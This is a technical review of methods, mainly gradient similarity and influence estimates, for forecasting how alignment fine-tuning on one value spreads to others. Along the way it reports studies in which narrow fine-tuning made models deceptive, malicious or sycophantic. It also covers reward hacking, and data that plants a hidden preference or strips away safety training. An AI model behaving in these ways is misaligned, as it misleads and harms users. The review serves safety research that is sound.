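# Using gradient geometry to predict whether alignment training on one skill reaches another

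## What is being predicted, and what a gradient can say about it

Alignment training is the further training that developers give a language model to make it safe, honest or helpful. Its effects usually extend beyond the tasks in the training data. Suppose a chatbot flatters people's stories and poems, and its developer wants to train it on a few thousand examples of honest criticism of such work. The training will probably make the chatbot's criticism honest, but it may also make the chatbot blunter with someone in distress, more willing to contradict a doctor, or more careful about facts in general. The developer would like to know which before paying for the run. Researchers use the term "transfer" for a change in behaviour on a task or value that the training data did not cover. They have tried to predict it from the gradients of the model's loss, estimates of each training example's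 effect, and the model's internal activations.

Training a model on one value can change its adherence to others enough to make a forecast useful. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, trained separate copies of open models on single values, and tested the copies on the rest. Their transfer score is the change in adherence as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rise in adherence from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to 1 and scores 0.25, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scores −0.5. For one model, Qwen-3-8B, the average score on the value targeted by training was 0.33. On the other values, the average size of the score, ignoring its sign, was 0.18, more than half as large. In the worst case,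 training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give higher probability to example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other, and shifts probability from the worse response to the better one. Liu and colleagues used 5,000 examples per value for SFT and 4,000 pairs per value for DPO. Either method can adjust every weight in the model, or it can use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices of low rank. Gradient methods rely on LoRA because it makes the computation manageable. For Llama-2-7B, the LoRA gradient has less than 2% as many entries as the model has weights, according to *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024).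 A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during training.

The best-known case of transfer is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task leads to broad harmful behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code that users had not asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile preferences in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not do this, nor did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong medical advice and reward hacking (gaming the test that grades a task) as other kinds of training data that produce emergent misalignment.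 It mentions one possible explanation, that the training strengthens a harmful persona the model had already learned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds that the misalignment is uneven across test questions, so a useful forecast has to cover where the harm will appear as well as whether it will.

Training on well-intentioned data can also have harmful effects. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training for warmth and empathy made models sycophantic and substantially more prone to error. However, few studies directly test beneficial training, and much of the evidence below comes from cases where harmful behaviour spread.

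### One step of training

A loss is a number that is low when the model does well on a task. Its gradient is a vector of slopes, one for each weight, and gradient descent trains the model by moving the weights a short way in the opposite direction. If g_A is the gradient of task A's loss and h is the step size, one training step on A changes the weights by −h g_A.

Now take another task, B, which the step ignored. For a small enough move, any smooth loss changes by its own gradient multiplied into the move, weight by weight, and added up. So

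change in B's loss ≈ g_B · (−h g_A) = −h (g_A · g_B)

and the dot product of the two gradients carries the whole prediction. If it is positive, training on A lowers B's loss as well. If it is negative, the two tasks are in gradient conflict and training on A makes B worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reads the sign in the same way. The formula leaves out terms of the order of h², which depend on curvature, that is, on how fast the gradients themselves change as the weights move.

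A model with two weights illustrates the calculation. Let h be 0.01 and let task A's gradient be (3, 1), so that a step on A moves the weights by (−0.03, −0.01). Task B has gradient (1, 2), so its loss changes by 1 × (−0.03) + 2 × (−0.01) = −0.05. The table adds two more tasks.

| Task | Gradient | Dot product with A | Predicted change in loss | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 10 | −0.1 | 1 |
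| B | (1, 2) | 5 | −0.05 | 0.71 |
| C | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.71 |
| D | (−1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Task D depends on both weights, and training changes both. The change in the first weight raises D's loss by 0.03 and the change in the second lowers it by 0.03, so D's loss stays the same. A forecast of no transfer can therefore mean either that the tasks depend on different weights or that they depend on many of the same weights and the effects cancel.

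Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, tested the first-order approximation on a small network of 240,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978. This result applies only to single steps. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, likewise argues that the part the formula leaves out is negligible for one small step but can matter over a long run. Fine-tuning takes many steps. Each of the SFT runs by Liu and colleagues, with 5,000 examples in batches of 16, took a little over 300, and every step changed the gradients that the next prediction would depend on.

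Garima and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the dot product by the step size at each of a series of checkpoints and adding up the results. This is a sensible way to explain a run that has already happened, but a developer who has not started training has no checkpoints to use. Xia and colleagues compromise by taking their gradients from a short warm-up run on a random 5% of the data.

The prediction also depends on the optimiser. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which averages the gradient over recent steps and divides each entry by its own typical size. The first-order argument still holds if one uses Adam's step instead of the plain gradient descent step, but the predictions can differ greatly. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by practically the same distance, up or down according to the sign of the slope, so task A's gradient of (3, 1) would produce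 a move of (−0.01, −0.01). Task D's loss then falls by 0.02, where gradient descent predicted no change. Xia and colleagues therefore compare the target task's gradient with the Adam update that a training example would cause. That update depends on averages from earlier steps, which is another reason for the warm-up run.

Another limit, which applies at any step size, is that the formula predicts changes in loss, while transfer is a change in behaviour. To get a gradient for "honesty", someone has to write examples of honest answers and choose a loss over them, and the formula then predicts how the probability of those answers will change. Xia and colleagues found, across several models and ordinary benchmark tasks, that a lower loss on held-out examples did not always bring higher accuracy. Replacing the loss with another quantity that has a gradient can bring the prediction closer to behaviour.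 Paulo and colleagues, for example, sample a model's own answers to test questions, have a second model rate how harmful each answer is, and weight each answer's gradient by its rating.

### Cosine or dot product

The cosine similarity of two gradients is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. For A and B it is 5 / (√10 × √5), or 0.71. C's gradient points in the same direction as B's but is a tenth as long, so its cosine similarity with A's is also 0.71. Ranking the side effects of training on A by cosine similarity would therefore place B and C equal, even though the step on A lowers B's loss ten times as much as C's.

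The derivation thus favours the dot product, but much of the practice with language models uses the cosine instead. The gradient of a response is normally an average over its tokens (word fragments), and Xia and colleagues found that this average is smaller for longer responses, so the dot product favours short ones. When they used it to choose training data for a set of hard reasoning tasks, the chosen examples were about a fifth as long as those chosen with the cosine. The model trained on them scored 37.4, against 41.5 with the cosine and 38.9 with examples taken at random. On two of the three benchmarks, the dot product did slightly worse than random selection. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the averaging rather than to the formula, and would prefer to select token by token if that didn't take too much computation.

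The cosine is an imperfect fix because it discards the gradient's length, which carries information. In Ren's analysis, one example's effect on another originates in the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, while the similarity of the two examples shapes where that effect lands. An example that the model already gets right may therefore have a gradient that points in exactly the relevant direction but has almost no effect. The angle may be enough to pick out examples whose gradients point the same way, but it is a poorer guide to which of sixty values will move furthest.

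The size of cosine to expect by chance also depends on the number of dimensions. In a plane, half of all random pairs of directions have a cosine of 0.71 or more in size, so the figure in the table is unremarkable. In 8,192 dimensions, the size to which Xia and colleagues compress their gradients, a random pair typically has a cosine of about 0.01 in size, and 0.05 would be well above chance. But even a cosine well above chance may not reflect anything relevant to alignment, because gradients from real text share a great deal that has no bearing on it. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues centre their harmfulness scores within each question. They note that without centring, the gradient could pick up features common to all the responses, such as being in English.

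### Three families of predictor

Gradient similarity compares the gradients of two whole tasks, by dot product or cosine. Influence methods estimate how much each training example changes a chosen behaviour, sometimes with a correction for curvature. Representation overlap compares the internal activations that two tasks or values produce, for instance through persona vectors. A persona vector is the difference in average activations between responses that show a trait and responses that show its opposite. The derivation above directly supports only the gradient-based families, so representation overlap needs a separate argument.

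### Forecasting, attribution and filtering

All of these scores serve three different purposes, and success at one is easily taken for success at another.

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating, before a model is trained on a given dataset, how often some unintended behaviour will occur after training. Its method adds the average activations of the training data to the original model's activations while the model answers test questions, and uses the resulting answers as the forecast. This takes about 20% of the GPU time of fine-tuning. A forecast is useful only if it takes less compute than the training run, because otherwise the developer could simply train the model and check its behaviour.

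Attribution begins after something has gone wrong, when the developer wants to know which examples were responsible. The essay *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* explains why this falls short of prediction. In its example, an Olmo model tended to validate the delusions of a user in psychosis after DPO, and an attribution score traced the change to a preference pair that favoured compliance over refusal. But the same dataset contained pairs that favoured refusal, and the score does not explain why those pairs didn't outweigh it. Every behaviour has some most influential example, whatever the dataset as a whole teaches, so predicting a behaviour requires estimating the net effect of all the examples.

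Filtering uses the scores to decide which examples to leave out of the data. This is less demanding than forecasting because only the order of the scores matters. Reddy and colleagues drop the curvature correction from their influence method for this reason, since they need to rank examples for removal, not estimate how much the loss would change. A filter can work well even if nobody knows how much damage the full dataset would have done.

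Filters also differ in what they need beforehand. The filter that Paulo and colleagues built needs answers sampled from a model that has already become misaligned, so it cannot help a developer avoid that training run. Reddy and colleagues did not need a failed run. They scored 939,343 examples from a public fine-tuning dataset against an existing collection of unsafe responses, using gradients from a small model that they had not fine-tuned on the data. However, they had to decide in advance what kind of harm to look for, just as Wang and colleagues must know which preference to ask about when they make a forecast, so neither method can catch a side effect that nobody has thought of.

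### How to tell whether a predictor works

The usual measure for forecasts of transfer between many values is Spearman's rank correlation. Liu and colleagues rank every pair of values by similarity, rank the pairs again by measured transfer, and correlate the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

No symmetric score can match measured transfer perfectly if transfer is stronger in one direction than the other. A cosine is the same whichever value comes first, but training on honesty may improve caution more than training on caution improves honesty. To estimate how much this limits prediction, Liu and colleagues correlated their measured transfer scores with a symmetrised version of the same scores and got 0.89. The asymmetry is real but mild, and it alone cannot explain a predictor's correlation falling far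 below 0.89.

Rank correlation can be high even when the predicted sizes are wrong, so it may not be the measure a developer needs. Wang and colleagues trained one model on data that looked innocuous but carried a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan. Their method correctly predicted that the model would name him as a favourite leader more often, but it forecast a rise from 9.4% of answers to 22%, and the actual figure after training was 98.4%. For New York City as a favourite place, the method also got the direction wrong, forecasting a rise from 75.8% to 83% when the share fell to 3.4%. Wang and colleagues call their predictions reliable, which overstates their accuracy in these two cases.

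A high rank correlation can also overstate how much a method predicts. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels forecast how DPO would change a model's values from the dataset alone, and reached a rank correlation of 0.741. They then found that most of the change came from the model becoming more reluctant to refuse. Many values rise and fall with refusal, so a method that detects only whether refusals will become rarer can put a long list of values in nearly the right order. The forecast is still correct, but it is one prediction rather than dozens.

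Researchers use the AUC to report how well a score separates harmful training examples from harmless ones. Reddy and colleagues describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen insecure-code example has a higher score than a randomly chosen secure-code example. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is easy to compute because it needs only labels and scores, but it cannot show that the high-scoring examples do any damage.

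That requires retraining. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model on wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the data and trained again, repeating this twelve times for each way of choosing the fifth to average out random variation between runs. Removing examples at random made almost no difference. Removing the examples that an influence estimate ranked highest lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing those it ranked lowest raised it to almost 55%. Every example in the set was bad advice, so the estimate had picked up something beyond the difference between good and bad advice.

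A higher AUC does not guarantee better results on retraining. In a second experiment, Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard, a classifier that rates harmfulness from the text alone, separated bad from good with an AUC of 0.9998, while EK-FAC, an influence estimate with an approximate correction for curvature, reached 0.9171. Yet retraining on data filtered with EK-FAC worked at least as well as retraining on data filtered with WildGuard. In the dataset made up entirely of bad advice, removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful left the misalignment rate roughly unchanged.

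## The case for gradient similarity between tasks

Training on one task changes a model's behaviour on another when it changes weights that the other task also uses. Researchers who rely on gradient similarity take gradients that point the same way as a sign that two tasks use the same weights, so that training on one also trains the other. On their view, a negative cosine between the gradients means that the tasks need different values for the same weights, and a cosine near zero means that training on either task should not affect the other.

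The first-order formula covers one small training step and holds whatever the reason the two tasks' gradients agree. A forecast for a whole training run also requires that agreement to last as the weights change, and shared machinery would be a reason to expect this. Suppose that honest criticism of a poem and honest answers to medical questions both depend on the same internal estimate of whether a statement is true. Training that gives this estimate more weight would help both tasks at step 300 as well as at step 1. But the gradients might also agree at the start because both sets of example answers are shorter than the model's usual ones. That agreement would fade once the model had learned to be brief, and nobody could distinguish the two cases using only the initial cosine similarity.

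### Origins in multi-task learning

The idea comes from multi-task learning, in which a single network learns several tasks at once and sometimes performs worse on them than separate networks would. Developers also add auxiliary tasks to help a network learn a main task, but these can make it worse at the main task instead. In 2018 Du and colleagues proposed using the auxiliary task's gradient on a given step only if its cosine similarity with the main task's gradient is positive. The cosine only has to predict the effect of one step, because the developer recomputes it at the next.

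In 2020 Yu and colleagues introduced gradient surgery, for tasks that all matter. If two tasks are in conflict, surgery replaces A's gradient with

g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

where ‖g_B‖ is the length of B's gradient. This removes the part of A's gradient that opposes B's and keeps the rest, which is perpendicular to B's. To continue the two-weight example, let task E have the gradient (−1, 1). Its dot product with A's gradient of (3, 1) is −2, so an ordinary step on A with a step size of 0.01 raises E's loss by 0.02. The formula adds (−1, 1) to A's gradient and gives (2, 2). A step that uses the new gradient leaves E's loss unchanged to first order and still lowers A's by 0.08, compared with 0.1 before. Yu and colleagues treat E's gradient in the same way and add the two results.

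Gradient surgery improves training without predicting anything. It could help even if conflict between task gradients at one step were unrelated to conflict at the next. Gradient conflict also does not predict how well multi-task training generalises.

Fifty and colleagues came closer to a forecast in 2021, when they set out to decide which tasks should share a network. During one joint training run, they take a trial step on task A alone and see what happens to B's loss. Their measure of task affinity is

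affinity of A for B = 1 − (B's loss after the step) / (B's loss before the step)

which is positive if the step on A helped B. For a small step of plain gradient descent, it is roughly h (g_A · g_B) divided by B's loss, so it is the dot product again on a different scale. But because it comes from a real step, it includes any effect of curvature within that step. It can also differ between the two directions, as transfer does and a cosine cannot. Fifty and colleagues average the scores over the run and use the averages to group the tasks.

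### A measured correlation with transfer

In *GradSim*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2023) compared gradient similarity with directly measured transfer. Their main dataset consists of tweets in 12 African languages, which the model classifies by sentiment. They measured how much training on each language helped with each of the others, which takes a separate experiment for every pair. To measure gradient similarity, they trained one model on all the languages together, using a quarter of the data, and averaged the cosines between the languages' gradients over that run. The table gives the Pearson correlation of several similarity measures with the measured transfer.

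| Similarity between two languages | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|
| Gradients of the classification layer | 0.70 |
| Gradients of the top encoder layer | 0.65 |
| Gradients of the bottom encoder layer | 0.45 |
| Embeddings after fine-tuning on the task | 0.47 |
| Embeddings before fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Linguistic features, such as syntax and sounds | 0.35 |
| Language family | 0.09 |

An embedding here is the average activation that a language's sentences produce, so the comparison is an early test of gradients against representation overlap. Gradients did better, but only in the upper layers. Part of the reason may be that gradients also reflect the model's errors, while embeddings capture only activations. In a final linear layer, the gradient for one example is the product of the model's error and the layer's input activations, so two gradients agree when both the errors and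 the activations are similar.

The subject of the tweets also seems to matter. The Swahili and Amharic tweets were largely about politics and administration, and the two languages trained well together even though they belong to different language families. Swahili and Xitsonga belong to the same family, but the Xitsonga tweets were about everyday life, and training on the two together hurt performance on both. Gradient similarity grouped Swahili with Amharic, whereas grouping by family would have put it with Xitsonga.

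Wang and colleagues then trained a separate model for each group of languages with similar gradients. Their average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 71.3. A single model for all the languages scored 60.0, a separate model for each language scored 68.3, and groups chosen by measuring transfer directly scored 71.5. On two other tasks, recognising names and tagging parts of speech, the gain over the next-best grouping was half a point or less.

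This is good evidence that gradients can carry information about transfer, but it is not enough to support alignment forecasts. A correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of the variation in transfer. The gradients came from a run that had already trained on every language, so the result does not establish that a developer could have predicted transfer beforehand, although one run on a quarter of the data still takes far less compute than 144 transfer experiments. All 12 languages also shared one task and one set of sentiment labels. Honesty and caution have no labels in common, and their gradients may be similar or different for reasons that were absent from this experiment.

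### Two arguments from theory

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's behaviour elsewhere if certain gradients overlap. These are gradients of the model's outputs, not of a loss function. When a model with a single output is fine-tuned on a few examples to reduce its squared error, the first update is a weighted sum of the output gradients for those examples. The set of all such weighted sums is the fine-tuning tangent space.

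The developer also wants the model's behaviour to stay the same on a second population of inputs. Moving the weights by one unit changes the outputs on this population by a root-mean-square amount that depends on the direction of the move. The overlap, γ, is the smallest such amount across all directions in the tangent space. With a single fine-tuning example there is only one direction, and γ is zero only if the output gradients across the second population are perpendicular to that example's gradient.

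The proof is easiest to follow for a linear model. Let r be the size of the change in outputs that the fine-tuning examples require, and let σ be the largest change in those outputs that one unit of movement can produce. The weights must then move by at least r/σ. All of this movement lies in the tangent space, so each unit of it changes the outputs on the second population by at least γ. Therefore

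spillover ≥ ½ (γ r / σ)²

where spillover is half the mean squared change in outputs on the second population. In a non-linear model the output gradients turn as the weights move, and later updates leave the original tangent space. Awasthi and colleagues show that for a small enough edit these complications are too small to cancel the main effect, and the bound survives with a smaller constant in place of ½.

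Keeping the update small therefore does not guarantee that it stays local. A penalty on movement can prevent unnecessary changes to the weights, but the edit itself requires a minimum amount of movement. Awasthi and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with a linear model and a model with one attention layer. They drew two populations of inputs from subspaces that shared anything from none to all of their directions, then fine-tuned on relabelled examples from the first population. Spillover to the second population rose as the subspaces shared more directions. In the attention model, the penalty kept the weights closer to their starting point, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

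They also tested whether spillover reaches the inputs most similar to the fine-tuning examples. Spillover increased when they gave the second population up to 80 times the variance of the first, which put its inputs further from those examples. This is almost automatic in the linear model, because larger inputs turn the same weight change into a larger output change. The result still shows that distance between inputs is a poor substitute for overlap between gradients.

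The theorem supports the idea that shared directions cause transfer, but it is a weak basis for forecasting. Spillover is a squared quantity, so a large improvement in honesty and an equally large decline would satisfy the bound equally well. The bound also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because γ is a minimum over directions and every new example adds more of them. The theorem requires the model to have more weights than outputs to fit, so it does not apply once the set passes a certain size. A language model has an output for every vocabulary entry at every token. With eight billion weights and a vocabulary of 150,000, it reaches the limit after about 53,000 tokens. The 5,000 training responses that Liu and colleagues used for each value would exceed that at eleven tokens each. Awasthi and colleagues themselves call for a more detailed study of real language models.

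The other argument is that gradient agreement may last throughout training. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe training with a kernel that measures how much an update to the model's score for one token in one context changes its score for another token in another context. Each entry is a dot product of two output gradients. Their "relatively stable kernel assumption" is that the relative pattern of these entries stays roughly the same during fine-tuning. If it holds, two contexts with a strong connection before training will keep it throughout, so measuring the connection once would be enough.

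Huang and colleagues take the assumption of a stable kernel from earlier work, which tested it on base models over limited periods of full-weight SFT. That leaves open whether it holds for DPO, for LoRA or for a model that has already been through alignment training. Even a perfectly stable kernel would not keep the cosine between two tasks constant, because the gradient of a loss combines output gradients with the model's current errors, which change as the model learns. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the effect of each SFT step on alignment depends on both the training data and a "rebound force", which varies with how aligned the model already is and how narrow its range of answers is. A stable kernel would therefore help a developer calculate a run step by step, updating the errors along the way, but it would not justify predicting the outcome from one cosine.

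### Keeping safety and ability apart

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may contain harmful examples that undo the model's safety training. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between the gradient of the customer's task and the gradient of a safety loss. The cosine was 0.02 when the data contained no harmful examples, and it fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, −0.09 at half, −0.13 at three quarters and −0.16 when all of it was. These values are small but much further from zero than chance would produce in so many dimensions, so the trend is unlikely to be an accident. Even at 0.02, the gradients may conflict within particular layers, because an average over the whole model can hide this.

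SafeGrad applies the surgery formula to the customer's gradient whenever it conflicts with the safety gradient, then adds the unaltered safety gradient. The safety loss measures how far the model's output probabilities on 100 safety examples have drifted from the original model's. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify sentiment, using data in which 5% to 25% of the examples were harmful. On average, the model gave unsafe responses to 49.4% of harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.0% after fine-tuning with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the customer's task was 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 93.7% with SafeGrad.

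Gradient surgery may explain only part of SafeGrad's improvement. At a harmful share of 20%, mixing safety examples into the customer's data left 32.7% of responses unsafe. SafeGrad left 11.7% unsafe with an ordinary SFT loss on the safety examples and 4.4% with the drift loss, so the choice of loss made a substantial difference. The gap between 32.7% and 11.7% doesn't isolate the effect of surgery either, because mixing 100 safety examples with 1,000 others gives them about a tenth of the weight in training, whereas SafeGrad adds a full safety gradient at every step.

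Yi and colleagues did not test whether the cosine predicts how much safety a run will lose. They measured cosines at harmful-data shares of 0%, 25% and above, and unsafe responses at shares from 5% to 25%, so the two sets of results overlap only at 25%. At that share, the cosine was −0.05, and 53.8% of responses were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning. With only 10% harmful data, 51.0% were already unsafe. If the damage levels off this early while the cosine keeps falling, the size of the cosine may not predict the size of the damage well.

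Safety training can itself do damage, for example by making a model worse at answering factual questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, try to prevent this with orthogonal gradient projection. They compute one gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful ones, and convert the pair into perpendicular unit vectors u₁ and u₂. The safety gradient g then becomes

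g − (g · u₁) u₁ − (g · u₂) u₂

so that, to first order, the update has no effect on either set of examples. Unlike the surgery of Yu and colleagues, this applies whether or not the gradients conflict. It therefore also discards any part of the safety update that would have made the model more helpful or truthful.

The table shows how SFT on 10,000 safety examples affected Qwen2.5-7B. StrongReject tests resistance to harmful requests, SimpleQA tests accuracy on short factual questions, IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions, and AdvGLUE tests robustness to adversarial changes to a task's wording.

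| Test | Original model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 |

Projection prevented most of the damage to factual accuracy and instruction-following, with a small loss in safety. It did almost nothing for robustness, which neither reference set represents. Projection also helped in a further experiment with DPO. Ordinary DPO lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.33 to 1.57. The score fell to 1.94 with only the helpfulness gradient projected out, and to 3.17 with only the truthfulness gradient projected out. These differences are small, on a test that the original model nearly always fails. But they come from an intervention, and they suggest that the damage to factual accuracy comes largely from the part of the update that lies along the truthfulness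 gradient, as the shared-machinery view predicts.

Another experiment by Sun and colleagues bears on whether it is possible to forecast which abilities a run will damage, although they did not try to do so. In the DPO runs, they normally recomputed the reference gradients every five steps, which gave a SimpleQA score of 3.35. Recomputing them every ten steps gave 2.91, and computing them only once, at the start, gave 1.50, no better than using no projection. By contrast, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was highest with the fixed gradients. But for factual accuracy, the directions that mattered at the start stopped being a useful guide during the run, and a forecast made before training would have only those directions to go on.

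### Choosing training data by agreement

Other methods leave the gradients as they are and use them to choose training data. *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2026) does this for preference training in ten languages. The model writes four responses to each prompt and scores them itself, and the best and worst become a preference pair for DPO. During each round of training, CONGRAD keeps a running average of each language's gradient. It removes conflicts between these averages with gradient surgery, then adds up the results to get a consensus gradient. In the next round, it keeps the half of each language's preference pairs whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity with the consensus gradient.

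After five rounds of training on the pairs CONGRAD selected, those that agreed most with the consensus, Llama-3-8B was preferred to the original model by a GPT-4o judge in 73.2% of comparisons. Training on all the pairs gave 66.5%, a random half 66.3%, and the half that agreed least with the consensus 64.3%. Selecting by agreement helped, and selecting the opposite half hurt slightly. But a much simpler filter, which keeps the pairs with the largest gap between the model's own scores for the two responses, reached 70.6% and was ahead of CONGRAD in the third and fourth rounds. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the best results were 69.2% for CONGRAD and 67.7% for the simpler filter.

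Li and colleagues also directly observed transfer in beneficial alignment training by testing Hindi, Vietnamese and Russian, which were absent from the training data. After five rounds, Llama's average win rate in these languages was 72.6% with CONGRAD, 71.9% with the simpler filter and 66.8% with all the pairs. Selecting data by gradient agreement across ten languages seems to favour data that also helps with other languages, though barely more than selecting by the model's own scores does. Li and colleagues did not compute gradients for the three new languages or predict which would gain most, so the result does not test whether gradients can predict transfer.

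The pairs that CONGRAD rejects are not necessarily bad. In one rejected pair, the preferred response described a Chinese family reunion with dumplings, and the other described a Western-style banquet. Li and colleagues describe this pair as valid data that conflicts with the consensus for cultural reasons. Another rejected pair relied on English puns about ice cream. A developer who used such a filter on values would risk removing what is distinctive about each value.

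In reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, gradients are more closely connected to behaviour. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a basic form of the training gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the model's expected accuracy. This removes one gap in the first-order argument, which otherwise predicts changes in loss rather than accuracy. GradAlign ranks training problems by the cosine between their gradients and the gradient on a small trusted set, and recomputes both gradients in every round because the model's answers change. The scoring adds about 65% to the training compute, which is acceptable for improving a run but a lot for a forecast. The paper tests the method by the model's final performance, so it too is a way of improving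 training.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing gradients with measured transfer in a language model. It uses a curriculum to select which of six domains (mathematics, programming, logic, simulation, tables or science) to train on at each step of reinforcement learning. The curriculum favours domains in which the model is currently learning and domains whose gradients have a high average cosine with those of the others, and it gives the second criterion four times the weight of the first. The raw cosines are all small, so the curriculum rescales them from 0 for the lowest domain to 1 for the highest. The rescaled values preserve the order of the domains but don't indicate how much transfer to expect.

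The curriculum raised average accuracy across 14 tests to 33.9% for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 31.8% for random sampling and 32.1% for a curriculum based only on how much the model is learning. For Llama-3.2-3B the corresponding figures were 31.3%, 29.2% and 28.5%. Yang and colleagues also trained the model on each domain alone and measured the effect on the others. Training on tables improved accuracy on simulation by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for training on mathematics. Tables gave some of the largest gains in other domains and mathematics the smallest, and the gradient scores also ranked tables above mathematics. The comparison is informal, because the paper gives no correlation coefficient across all the pairs of domains and the gradients came from the curriculum run, not the single-domain runs. The gradient scores were also high for every domain for roughly the first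 50 of some 190 steps, so they would have been little use for distinguishing between domains early in training.

Mathematics and programming are harder to reconcile with the shared-machinery view. Their gradients had weak and often negative cosines with those of every other domain, so the curriculum trained on them less than random sampling would have. Yet the two models scored higher with the curriculum than with random sampling in seven of eight comparisons on mathematics and programming tests, although some of the differences are within the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on the other domains strengthened general problem-solving, which improved mathematics and programming even though the cosines did not predict this transfer.

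## The case for influence estimates on single training examples

A task's gradient is an average over its examples, so it can hide large differences between them. If half of a dataset pushes a model towards refusing requests and the other half towards complying, the two halves may nearly cancel, leaving the dataset's gradient with a cosine similarity close to zero with a safety task's gradient. Influence estimates avoid this by working on one example at a time. The case for them is that examples differ widely in how far they spread a behaviour, even within one narrow dataset, so a developer who finds the worst examples can change the outcome by removing them.

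### How an influence function works

The method comes from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to neural networks. They start from a question about retraining: how would the model's behaviour on a test case change if one training example had been missing? Retraining the model once for every example would answer this, but it takes far too long. Instead, they give the example a small extra weight ε in the training loss and calculate how the best-fitting model weights would shift. To first order,

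change in behaviour ≈ −ε (g_behaviour · H⁻¹ g_example)

where H is the Hessian of the training loss, averaged over the whole dataset. Removing one of n examples corresponds to setting ε to −1/n.

The example's gradient, g_example, gives the direction and strength of the example's push on the weights. The push is weak if the model already fits the example well.

The inverse Hessian turns this push into the movement that would remain after training had settled again. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. Curvature is high in directions where moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data, and dividing by it leaves only a small movement. The same push moves the weights much further in directions that the rest of the data hardly constrains.

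The dot product of the movement with the behaviour's gradient, g_behaviour, then gives the change in behaviour, as in the formula for a single training step. The behaviour can be anything that has a gradient, such as the probability of a particular answer or a weighted average over hundreds of answers.

The curvature term can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose the behaviour is measured by a loss with gradient (3, 1), and the two examples have gradients (1, 2) and (−1, 3). Their dot products with the behaviour's gradient are 5 and 0, so the second example seems irrelevant. If the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second, dividing (3, 1) by these values gives (0.3, 1), and the dot products become 2.3 and 2.7. The second example now ranks higher because the rest of the data keeps the first weight nearly fixed, so the example's effects through the two weights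 no longer cancel.

Koh and Liang found the same thing in a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out of the formula, every 7 in the training data appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but many of the training images that the full formula identified as harmful were 7s. For a simple classifier of all ten digits, the full formula's estimates closely matched the results of removing images and retraining.

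The formula assumes that the training loss is at its minimum and curves upwards in every direction. Language models meet neither condition, because developers stop training earlier and the loss is flat or curves downwards in many directions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and adds a damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction. The choice of λ can change the ranking. In the two-weight example, setting it to 10 gives products of 0.33 and 0.12, which puts the first example ahead again. As λ grows, the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product.

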